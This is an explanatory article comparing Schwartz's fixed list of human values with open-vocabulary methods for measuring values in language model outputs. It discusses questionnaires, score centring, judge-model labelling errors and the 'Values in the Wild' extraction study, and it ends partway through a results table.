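# Measuring values in language model outputs with open vocabularies and with fixed lists

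## What counts as a value, and what "open vocabulary" means

Large language models are programs that generate text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Much of what people ask these assistants has no single right answer. For example, a reply to a student who wants career advice may give most weight to salary, personal fulfilment, or the family's expectations. Researchers call these considerations values. They study which values a model tends to express, partly to check whether training had the effect its developers intended and partly because so many people now read the replies.

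Researchers measure values in two broad ways. With a fixed inventory, experts settle on a list of values before anyone examines a text, and each model gets a score for every value on the list. The usual choice is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) still uses it, reporting scores for 106 models, and justifies the choice partly by the list's balance, since it includes orientations with opposite meanings. With open-vocabulary measurement, a study can find or score values without being limited to a list set in advance. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used this approach and found 3,307 differently named values in several hundred thousand conversations.

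The counts of ten and 3,307 differ partly because the larger one reflects finer distinctions between values, and partly because researchers disagree about what the word "value" covers.

### Two definitions

In Schwartz's theory, which dates from 1992, a basic value is a trans-situational goal that varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives this definition. "Trans-situational" means that the goal applies across situations, so someone who values security does so at work, when voting and when looking for a flat. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) uses this feature to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.

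How a person ranks their values matters just as much. Nearly every action serves some values at the expense of others, so knowing a person's values in Schwartz's sense means knowing which ones they would give up for which others. He adds that people seldom think about their values until an action they are considering brings two cherished ones into conflict.

Schwartz built on an older list by Milton Rokeach, whose theory Steinert (2023) summarises in *Psychology and Value*. Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that a particular way of behaving or end state of existence is preferable to its opposite. He thought that all people share the same 36 values and differ only in how they rank them. Eighteen are terminal values, or desirable end states such as self-respect and pleasure, and 18 are instrumental values, or ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. Respondents to his survey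 ranked the values within each set by importance.

Huang and colleagues define a value much more loosely, as "any normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". (Normative considerations concern what is good or what one ought to do, as opposed to what is the case.) Elsewhere they word it more strongly, as a consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. The first wording is safer because the method uses only outputs. They acknowledge that they judge from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. Under either wording, a consideration can count as a value on the basis of one response, without recurring in other situations or outranking anything else.

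The judge model, the language model that reads the conversations and names the values in them, identified "clarity" in 16.6% of the subjective conversations and "thoroughness" in 14.3%. Both were among the five most common values. Even a routine task can be labeled with several values. In one sample extraction, a user asks an assistant to shorten product titles for a website that sells artificial goods, and the assistant does so. The judge model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When Huang and colleagues instructed it to list only values that the assistant had explicitly stated, it listed none for the same conversation.

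Clarity belongs on the list under their definition, since a preference for short, plain titles shaped the reply. It probably does not belong under Schwartz's, because clear wording is a standard for texts and so looks more like a norm than a goal in life. Schwartz also derives each of his values from at least one of three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Clear speech could count as part of coordinated social interaction, but only loosely. Thoroughness might pass as a form of achievement, though the 2012 revision narrows achievement to success in the eyes of other people. Both labels fit Rokeach's definition more easily, because it includes ways of behaving, and his instrumental values include being logical and being helpful.

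Huang and colleagues argue for a closer fit with Schwartz. They note that clarity, thoroughness and a few other service-related values appear across many contexts, and so look trans-situational. Thoroughness, for example, was one of the three values whose frequency varied least from task to task. This satisfies one of Schwartz's conditions but doesn't show that the values are ranked by importance. A label can appear everywhere because it describes competent assistance, even if the model never has to give up anything for it. This affects how to read the main findings, because practical and epistemic values (those to do with knowledge and reasoning) make up more than half of all the value expressions that Huang and colleagues counted. A follower of Schwartz could accept all those labels as accurate descriptions of the text and still deny that many of them name values.

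### Schwartz's ten values

The table lists each value with its goal, its broader group, and the narrower values into which Schwartz and colleagues split it in 2012.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Stimulation |
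| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Security–personal, security–societal |
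| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

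Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, which makes this a theory and more than a list. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, universalism, and then self-direction again. Achievement is beside power because a person who seeks success for its own sake will often strengthen their social position too. It is across from benevolence because the same person may neglect others who need help. Conformity and tradition share a single wedge because both involve putting society's expectations before the self. Tradition is on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite.

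The four higher-order groups form two axes across the circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but which values go together and which conflict seems to stay the same.

Schwartz's ten values could have been more or fewer. In 1992 he described them as a continuum of motives and called his own division of it arbitrary, and a later paper of his compares the continuum to the circle of colours. The 2012 revision divided the same continuum into 19 values. Schwartz and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value, and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers supported treating the 19 values as distinct and largely supported their predicted order.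 Researchers can merge neighbouring values to get back to the original ten, or to form four groups or two.

It is harder to tell whether the circle leaves any values out, and Schwartz concedes that no test can settle it. His best evidence that it doesn't comes from 18 countries where local researchers added survey items for values they thought might be missing. Each added item correlated as expected with one of the existing ten values, and no eleventh emerged. But in the 2012 paper, the survey item about health, which was classed under security, landed far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. These studies all concern people, and none tested whether the ten values cover what an assistant does when it shortens a product title.

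### Three methods with one name

The phrase "open vocabulary" is older than the study of language models' values. Psychologists who analyse text used to rely mostly on closed vocabularies, in which researchers decide beforehand which words belong to which category and what each category means. LIWC, the most popular closed-vocabulary program, counts words in more than 60 categories. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, a 2016 study of Facebook posts, lists "earn", "hero" and "win" as examples from LIWC's achievement category. An earlier study of Facebook language, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, tested whether LIWC or an open-vocabulary method, whose features do not come from a lexicon fixed in advance, predicts more about the writers. In work on language models, the phrase now covers three procedures that differ in what the researcher must supply.

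In free extraction, a judge model reads a text and names the values it finds in its own words. Huang and colleagues used this method. They prompted the judge model to name each value in one to four words and supplied no candidates, so the list of values is a result of the study. Each short name, such as "epistemic humility", is a label. Free extraction isn't limited by an expert's list, but its results depend on which values the judge model tends to notice and how it tends to name them.

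In named-value scoring, the researcher names a value, and a model scores how far a text supports or opposes it. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, call their scoring model open-vocabulary because it accepts any value by name, including values absent from its training data. They formally define measurement as a function w = f(V, D), where D is the text, V is a set of values v₁ to vₙ, and w is a row of n numbers giving the importance of each value in V. Because V is an input, someone has to list the values before scoring can start, and a value missing from the list gets no score, however prominent it is in the text.

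The vocabulary is open in the sense that a researcher can change the list of values between studies without training a new model or hiring experts to write new questions. Each study still needs a list. When Ye and colleagues applied their method to 17 language models, they took their values from four existing theories, including Schwartz's. A researcher who supplies only Schwartz's ten values will measure only those ten, even though the tool can accept others.

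The third procedure yields derived dimensions. The researcher starts with scores for many specific values across many models and looks for values whose scores vary together. If models that express a lot of "caution" also express a lot of "harm prevention" and little "playfulness", one underlying dimension may account for all three, and the researcher names it afterwards. The resulting list can be as short as a fixed inventory, but it comes from data on models rather than from a theory of human motives. It also depends on which values and models were included, so no dimension of humour can emerge if every value related to humour was left out.

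### What to ask of a measurement

Coverage is the share of value-laden content that a method can register. If a hundred replies each express one value, and a list has a place for the values in seventy of them, its coverage is 70%. The figure depends on who decides what counts as value-laden. Schwartz's ten values miss a great deal of what Claude expresses if clarity counts as a value, but much less if it is only a norm of good writing.

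Comparability means that scores from different models, dates, languages or people are on the same scale. A fixed inventory doesn't guarantee this, even though it scores every model on the same ten values, because the scores can still measure different things. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct equivalence for the question of whether a concept such as values means the same for a language model as for a person. For example, the definition of hedonism mentions sensuous gratification, and it is unclear what a high score would mean for a program without senses.

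A measurement is reliable if a second measurement, or a second rater, gives the same result. In free extraction, a reliable judge model returns much the same labels when it reads a conversation again. In a questionnaire, the items written for one value must also correlate with one another. This is harder to achieve for broad values, even within a fixed list. To cover everything that a value such as tradition includes, Schwartz had to choose diverse items, and diverse items correlate weakly. Tradition had the lowest internal reliability of the ten values, which was one reason for the move to 19 narrower values.

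A measurement can be reliable but uninformative. A judge model that attached "professionalism" to every polite reply, for example, would be perfectly consistent and reveal almost nothing. Construct validity requires a score to behave as a measure of the thing it is named after should. Schwartz's circle helps test this because it makes predictions that can fail. For instance, scores for self-direction and stimulation should rise together, and scores for power and benevolence should move in opposite directions. The circle also has implications for opinions outside the questionnaire. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, which had more than 35,000 respondents, people who put more weight on conformity and tradition agreed less that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who put more weight on universalism and hedonism agreed more, roughly as the definitions would suggest.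 Free labels come without such predictions, so it is harder to detect when they are wrong.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts behaviour that was not used to compute it. With people, the standard example is a test that forecasts job performance. With a language model, one might test whether a high score for security, computed from advice about careers and money, predicts that the model will refuse risky requests on quite different subjects. Labelling a set of replies "cautious" only summarises them, so finding that those same replies are cautious does not show that the label predicts anything.

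### One reply, coded two ways

Huang and colleagues illustrate their definition with an invented case. A user complains to an assistant that their job does not match their role. If the assistant suggests taking the initiative to reshape the role, the value is "personal agency". If it presents the mismatch as a chance to build new skills, the value is "professional growth".

If a researcher codes the suggestion to reshape the role with Schwartz's ten values, the nearest fit is self-direction, whose definition includes independent action, choosing and creating. The 19-value version has a more precise match, self-direction–action, which means freedom to determine one's own actions. Either code places the reply on Schwartz's circle next to stimulation and well away from conformity and security, so it also records, in effect, that the assistant favoured initiative over accepting the role as given.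 The researcher can add the reply to a thousand others, compute a score for self-direction and compare it with another model's score. The score can also be compared with a survey of people, if the researcher assumes construct equivalence.

However, the code doesn't record the setting. Huang and colleagues found specific forms of "autonomy" such as "team autonomy" at work, "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education, and a coder with ten categories would probably file most of these under self-direction too. The difference between the two possible replies, changing the job and changing oneself, may also be lost. "Professional growth" resembles achievement, but Schwartz defines achievement as success by other people's standards, and the advice to learn new skills doesn't mention other people. It fits better under self-direction–thought in the 2012 paper, which includes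 the freedom to cultivate one's own abilities. A careful coder with only the ten categories could well give both replies the same code.

The free labels preserve that difference, but they have no defined relation to one another. "Personal agency" comes with no list of similar or opposing values, and the label alone doesn't show whether it is the same value as the "human agency" that Claude tends to express in discussions of technology ethics. Another judge model might have labelled the same reply "proactivity". Until somebody decides which labels belong together, comparing a count of "personal agency" in one model with a count of "proactivity" in another is of little use.

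The result of named-value scoring would depend on the list used. The reply should get a positive score if the list includes "self-direction" or "personal agency", but might not if it includes only "professional growth".

It is also unclear whose value this is. Schwartz defines values as principles in the holder's own life, but the independence here is the user's. A strict coder could argue that an assistant that cares about the user's independence is showing benevolence, which falls under self-transcendence rather than openness to change. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because they count any consideration that influences the response, whoever benefits. With only one reply, neither coding can show whether the assistant would still recommend initiative to a user who had more to lose.

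## Measuring against a fixed list, and the case for doing without one

A researcher can apply Schwartz's list to a language model either by giving the model a questionnaire and scoring its answers, or by collecting text the model has written and coding it with the ten or 19 values. Both methods produce scores on the same values, but they go wrong in different ways, and some of the usual arguments for an open vocabulary apply only to questionnaires.

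### How a questionnaire produces a score

Schwartz wrote two main questionnaires for people. The older one, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists values such as "wealth" and "social order". Respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. To get a model's answers, a researcher puts each item and its response options into a prompt and asks for a number, preferably in a new conversation each time so that one answer can't affect the next. The model's raw score for a value is its average rating on that value's items.

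Raw scores are hard to compare because respondents use the scale differently. Some people and some models rate almost everything as important. Schwartz corrects for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting the respondent's average rating over all the items from their score for each value.

The table shows this for two invented models and five values. Each value has the same number of items, and 6 means "very much like me".

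| Value | Model A, raw | Model B, raw | Model A, centred | Model B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.2 | 5.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Self-direction | 4.6 | 5.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Security | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Model B's raw scores are all 0.6 higher than model A's, so it seems to rate power, and every other value, more highly. After centring, the two profiles are identical. This happens whenever two sets of answers differ by a constant a, because the mean also rises by a: (r + a) − (m + a) = r − m.

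Centring suits Schwartz's theory, which focuses on how a person ranks their values. But it removes the overall level, so if model B really did hold all five values more strongly, the centred scores would not show it. Centred scores also sum to zero, so a model can't score above average on every value, and a change in its answers about power will shift its scores for the other four. With ten centred values that all vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is always −1/9, even if the respondents answered at random. Negative correlations alone therefore don't support Schwartz's circle. A researcher has to show that opposite values correlate more negatively than neighbouring ones.

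The correction also fails when scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose a third model tends to rate every value 1.2 points higher than model A does. Its scores for universalism and benevolence should be 6.4 and 6.2, but the scale stops at 6, so both are recorded as 6. After centring, both are +0.72, and the scores no longer show the model's preference for universalism. A model that has learned to agree strongly with every admirable statement could easily have its scores capped in this way.

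### A survey of 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?*, which appeared in September 2026, uses Schwartz's ten values but neither of his questionnaires. Its 242 questions come from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, economics and social life, so the models can be compared with about 95,000 people who answered the same questions between 2017 and 2022. Each model got every question in 625 settings, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community and social hierarchy. That comes to about 150,000 queries per model. The paper reports a total of about 31.8 million queries, which is twice what 106 models would need at that rate, and doesn't explain the difference.

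The study had to map the survey questions onto Schwartz's ten values because the questions were not written to measure them. Five language models each marked the values that a question involves, and the study kept those marked by a majority. It then converted the answers to numbers from 0 ("not at all important") to 1 ("very important") and scored each value as the average over its questions.

The mapping is open to doubt. For the question "how important friends are in your life", all five models chose stimulation and conformity, but Schwartz's definitions suggest benevolence, which is about the welfare of people one is close to. The study treats unanimous votes as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training data can easily make the same mistake.

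The main finding is that the models' values are close to each other and far from people's. Across the ten dimensions, the twelve closed-source models in the paper's main table were on average 0.98 away from the human mean, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 for people. Stimulation was the top value for nine of the twelve. Most of the leading models came closest to a type of person that makes up 10.5% of the human sample and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The paper attributes this to training, which it says pushes models towards a narrow, idealised set of values.

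Another possible explanation is that the models use the response scales differently from people, and the scoring has no centring step to rule this out. One of the study's five human types, with 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, as would people who avoid strong answers. About 92% of the squared distance between models and human groups comes from differences in average scores rather than spread, and a general tendency to give stronger answers would raise those averages. Centring both sets of scores would show how much of the gap remains.

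The high scores for stimulation also depend on how the questions were mapped to values, since a model scores higher on stimulation if it says that friends are very important. That one question out of 242 can't produce the result by itself, but the evidence that Schwartz's own questionnaires measure his values doesn't apply to a set of questions that five language models sorted.

### Coding free text with the same list

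The second procedure starts from text, such as a model's replies to users. A coder, which can be a dictionary, a trained classifier or a judge model, labels each passage with any of the ten or 19 values it expresses. The profile is usually the share of passages, or of words, that belong to each value. This measures how often a value comes up, whereas a questionnaire measures its rated importance.

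*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) took the first approach. Its dictionary works like the word-counting program LIWC, but with Schwartz's values as the categories. The method takes little computation, gives the same result every time and lets anyone check which words produced a score. However, it ignores context. If "safe" counts towards security, so does the advice "you don't have to play it safe", which recommends the opposite.

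A trained classifier can take context into account, but people first have to label thousands of examples. The ValueEval competitions provide such data. The 2024 edition has about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, each labeled for the 19 values. A classifier trained on them gives a probability for each value in a new sentence and assigns every value whose probability passes a threshold.

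The results are poor. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds), and a perfect classifier scores 1. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that the best English entry in the 2024 competition reached an average F1 of about 0.28 over the 19 values. The paper's own best system, which combines several classifiers, reached 0.332. Classifiers do much better at deciding whether a sentence expresses any value at all (an F1 of about 0.73) than at deciding which one.

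Much of Yeste and Rosso's improvement came from changing the probability threshold above which a classifier assigns a label. The threshold is normally 0.5, but the probabilities for rare values such as humility and hedonism seldom exceed it. Choosing a better threshold raised their basic classifier's score from 0.282 to 0.315 without changing the model. Two researchers building value profiles with the same classifier and the same text can therefore report different amounts of hedonism if they set the threshold differently.

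A judge model needs no training examples. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, tried two kinds of prompt on the ValueEval sentences. With one, the model chose which of the 19 values a text expressed, given a one-line definition of each, or answered "neutral". With the other, it answered yes or no about a single value. On Mishra and Morren's own samples, the best model with the yes-or-no prompt scored 70 out of 100. On the official test, two other models scored 23 and 25, about the same as the organisers' simple classifier at 24. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, but the cause of the drop probably still applies to newer ones. Mishra and Morren suspect that the values were distributed differently in the two sets, and they had chosen their own samples so that about half the sentences expressed the value in question.

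Suppose a judge model finds 70% of the sentences that express tradition and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. If 500 out of 1,000 sentences express tradition, it finds 350 of them and wrongly flags 100 others, for an F1 of 0.74. If only 30 do, it finds 21 and wrongly flags 194 others, so the F1 falls to 0.17 and the profile shows tradition in 21.5% of the sentences when the true figure is 3%. A researcher therefore has to test a judge model on text in which values are as rare as they are in the text it will code.

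Some of the difficulty comes from the human labels. Mishra and Morren give an example from the training data, a news sentence in which Donald Trump says that the US Supreme Court has not properly addressed election fraud. It is labeled self-direction–thought, the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities, which few readers would guess from the sentence alone. News and manifestos also differ a great deal from an assistant's replies, so none of these scores measures how well the same methods would code a model's career advice.

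### Which values the judge models confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, studied the kinds of mistakes judge models make. Their test set, from a study published in July, has 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. One text says that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, and the correct answer is self-direction. The models were given the names of the ten values without definitions and had to rank the three best matches.

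Across 20 model runs, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right. People also found the task hard. Two annotators, working independently with definitions and examples, chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

The high scores need careful interpretation because language models chose the reference values. Chetvergov and colleagues had two models label a large pool of texts, kept the texts on which the two agreed, and selected the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. The models agreed on only about a third of the texts that both had labelled, so the test consists of unusually clear cases. Other models may also score well partly because they resemble these two, but this effect seems to be minor. On the 611 texts where both people also chose the reference value,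 accuracy was 70.6%, slightly higher than on the full set.

When models chose the wrong value, 50.9% of their errors were neighbours of the correct value on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% if each model's wrong answers had fallen at random. Researchers can make this comparison only because the list has a structure, which free labels lack.

Many of the confusions run in one direction, as these rates from Chetvergov and colleagues show.

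| Correct value | Value chosen instead | How often | How often the reverse happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models confuse only stimulation and hedonism about equally in both directions. They tend to mistake universalism, a concern for everyone, for kindness towards particular people, so a call for equal access to medical care may be coded as charity. One-way errors like this don't cancel out in a large sample. Openness to change should have made up about 30% of the texts but accounted for about 35% of the models' first choices, while conservation's share was three percentage points too low.

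The errors also differ between judge models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B fairly rarely made most of the common mistakes. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Two research groups using SOLAR and Granite to code the same replies could therefore describe the same assistant as thrill-seeking and pleasure-seeking, respectively. A fixed list gives comparable scores only if researchers use the same judge model throughout or measure and correct for each judge's errors.

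### The case for an open vocabulary

One argument against the fixed list is that it derives from human needs. A language model has no body to feed and no group whose survival depends on it, so there is little reason to expect its outputs to vary along the same lines. *Do LLMs Have Values?* concedes that human scales may miss value features that aren't human, and calls for methods designed for language models.

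The usual reply is that the theory aims to cover all human motives, and that models learn from human writing and mostly answer human requests, so their responses should usually appeal to human motives, whatever the models themselves are like. The ten values divide up a continuum, so a value the list doesn't name should still have a place on the circle. For example, "learner autonomy" falls under self-direction. This works for labels that name goals in someone's life, but less well for standards of writing such as "clarity".

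A related objection is that a coder using a fixed list can record only the values on it. A coder who must choose one of ten values will always return one, even if the text expresses no value or one that isn't on the list, and the resulting profile won't show the error. When Chetvergov and colleagues built their test set, the first model gave every text a value, but the second could answer "none" and did so for 12% to 31% of the texts, depending on which value the first had chosen. Without that option, all of those texts would have counted towards one of the ten values.

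Defenders of the list can point to its record in dozens of countries, and researchers have continued to test the 19-value version. *A Refined Theory of Basic Personal Values* tested it on 506 people in Russia, after earlier trials in 11 countries. The answers supported 19 separate values and mostly confirmed their predicted order. No set of free labels has a comparable record. But the circle might not hold for language models, so researchers have to check separately whether models' answers correlate in the same way.

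The list also lets researchers compare models with people, since large surveys have used the same values and sometimes the same questions. An open vocabulary might include values such as "epistemic humility", which no international survey has measured. A developer who wants to know whether a model puts more weight on tradition than the public in Brazil or Japan has little choice but to use a list that has also been used to survey people.

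The remaining argument is that questionnaire scores predict behaviour poorly. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue this about people in *Values in words*. They collected writing, values and everyday behaviours from 767 online participants, then applied their findings to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. They conclude that the most popular ways of assessing values are only weakly related to everyday behaviour, and that people's free writing predicts it better than questionnaires do.

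This comparison changes two things at once, so it supports an open vocabulary less clearly than is often assumed. In a questionnaire, people rate themselves on the researcher's list, while in the free-writing method they write whatever they like and the analysis draws its themes from their words. The advantage could come from the writing, the freer themes or both. Separating them would require coding the same writing with Schwartz's ten values and checking whether it still predicts behaviour better than the questionnaire. Ryan Boyd, the first author, later helped build the Personal Values Dictionary, which makes this kind of test possible.

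### Closed questions and fixed lists are different things

Much of the debate about language models involves the same confusion. How the model answers and which values the researcher looks for are separate choices, and all four combinations are possible.

| | The model picks from response options | The model writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list of values** | Portrait Values Questionnaire; World Values Survey questions mapped to the ten values | Personal Values Dictionary; ValueEval classifiers; a judge model with Schwartz's definitions |
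| **No fixed list** | New rating questions for any value the researcher wants to study | Free extraction; named-value scoring |

The best-known evidence against questionnaires concerns the columns of this table and comes from a study of the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with political statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also changed with the wording of the instruction and of the statements, and again when the models could answer at length. The models tested are long out of date, but the study had a lasting influence on how researchers think about multiple-choice tests of values.

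More recent evidence suggests that closed answers still depend on context. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, adding social norms to the prompt significantly affected the scores for eight of the ten values, and adding a social hierarchy affected six. Asking models to reason step by step also changed the scores, though by less than 0.06 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper averages over many settings and reports the spread. This gives a steadier estimate of how a model answers survey questions, but it can't show that the model would express the same values when a user asks for advice.

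Ye and colleagues describe another problem with standard tests in their review of psychological testing for language models. A model may have seen the questions during training and can then reproduce a memorised answer. This is a real possibility with Schwartz's questionnaires, which have been in print for decades. It is much less of a problem with user conversations that took place after training ended.

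None of this is evidence against applying a fixed list to free text. If a judge model codes an assistant's replies with Schwartz's 19 values, the assistant never sees a questionnaire, has no options to choose from and can't recall a memorised answer. The evidence from Röttger and colleagues is a reason to replace closed questions with free text, which a researcher can do while keeping the list. A researcher who drops the list but asks models to rate "epistemic humility" from 1 to 6 still has all the problems of closed questions.

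Moving to free text, however, means that human survey data can't be compared directly with the model results. Surveys record how important people say a value is, whereas coded text records how often it comes up. A model that mentions security in 12% of its replies can't be compared with a person who rates security at 4.8 out of 6. To compare them, researchers would have to collect people's answers to the same requests and code them with the same judge model. Frequency also depends on what users ask, so an assistant that gets many questions about home insurance will often mention security, whatever its priorities.

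A fixed list finds only the values it names, even when the replies are free text. Researchers can measure this problem by letting the coder answer "none" and reporting how often it does. But to learn which values the uncoded replies express, a person or a model has to read them and name the values without the list.

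## Extracting value labels from free text

Free extraction turns a large set of conversations into a list of value names with a count for each. Researchers decide which conversations to include, what the judge model should look for, and which of its answers to discard, and each decision changes the list. Huang and colleagues published their prompts along with their results, so readers can trace these effects in their study.

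### Choosing the conversations

Huang and colleagues started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The users had free or Pro accounts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of the conversations. Anthropic has released many newer models since, so the frequencies mostly describe how an older model responded to requests during one week.

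Many requests leave little room for a value judgement. Huang and colleagues filtered these out by having a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, place each conversation on one of four levels. Level 1 is for questions with a single verifiable answer, such as the capital of France. Level 2 is for established knowledge that needs some adapting, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. At level 3 the answer depends on the user's circumstances, as with a two-week itinerary for Italy, and at level 4 it depends entirely on personal preference, as with whether to become a vegetarian. They kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. In a manual check of 90 conversations, the filter had correctly kept or removed 97.8%.

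The percentages in the results are therefore shares of subjective conversations, and the filter probably affects some values more than others. The filter's examples of level 2 include a question about the symptoms of diabetes. A reply that urges the user to see a doctor expresses caution, but it is excluded from the count. Honesty is also hard to measure without factual questions, because those are where an assistant can most clearly make a mistake and admit it.

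### Implicit and stated values

Huang and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge model. They told it to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps achieve them, promotes values through its own choices and framing, adds considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirects a request. The judge wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then a list of labels of one to four words each, or "none" if the assistant clearly demonstrated no values. The prompt did not limit the number of labels.

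These instructions cover implicit values as well as stated ones. An assistant that presents several sides of a controversy expresses fairness implicitly, and it states the value if it adds that people need balanced information to make good decisions. Huang and colleagues justify counting both by citing the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose rather than from what they say.

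A second prompt counts only stated values. One example comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A user asks the assistant to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant describes the views of scholars on both sides and recommends consulting a qualified one. When the user insists and asks for a text that calls the trading forbidden, the assistant gives much the same answer. With the main prompt, the judge model listed epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. With the stated-only prompt, it listed only epistemic humility and deference to expertise.

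The two kinds are hard to tell apart even in this example. The assistant said outright that it should not take a position on a religious matter, which is a clear statement of neutrality, but "neutrality" is missing from the stated values.

Across the full sample, the values Claude stated were mostly ethical and epistemic. "Intellectual honesty" appeared in 2.6% of conversations, "harm prevention" in 0.9% and "epistemic humility" in 0.8%. Claude stated its values more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues suggest that these conversations may reveal its core priorities more clearly.

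That interpretation needs caution for two reasons. First, an assistant usually explains a refusal but seldom needs to explain why it complies, so stated values will cluster around refusals whatever the assistant's priorities are. Second, the stated-only prompt instructed the judge model to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism unless the assistant particularly emphasised them, which is partly why service values are nearly absent from the stated list.

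To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues extracted user values only when they were stated. For example, if someone planning a family reunion writes that it should strengthen family bonds, the judge model should extract "family bonds", but it should not infer "economic inclusivity" from a remark that a resort costs more than a campground. Under this rule, 54.9% of conversations contained no user value. The share was only 35.7% under a separate prompt, which was used to classify how the assistant responded to the user's values and also included values that the user strongly implied. The two prompts had different purposes, but the gap of 19 percentage points suggests how much the share of conversations counted as value-laden depends on the prompt's wording.

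### The privacy rule

No person read the conversations in the sample. The judge model was instructed to omit private information, and the system then removed any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations. A final automated audit checked what was left for private details.

Removing rare labels protects users but also affects the measurement. Suppose 50 conversations express much the same unusual value, but the judge model words it in 25 different ways, each used twice. All 25 labels could fall below the threshold, and the value would then disappear from the results. A common value survives because some of its wordings will recur often enough to pass the threshold. The final count of 3,307 labels leaves out an unknown number of rare ones and includes near-synonyms such as "technical excellence" and "technical competence".

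The rule also limits how far anyone can check a result. Huang and colleagues worked with totals and could normally relate only two features at a time, such as values and tasks. If a label looked odd, they could see which tasks it tended to accompany but couldn't read the conversations behind it.

### What the judge model found

The judge model listed an average of 4.0 values per conversation and answered "none" for only 1.4% of conversations. The table shows the share of conversations for each label in the assistant's or the users' top ten. A dash means the label was outside that side's top ten.

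| Label | Assistant's values | Users' stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | – |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | – |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | – |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | – |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Directness | – | 1.5% |
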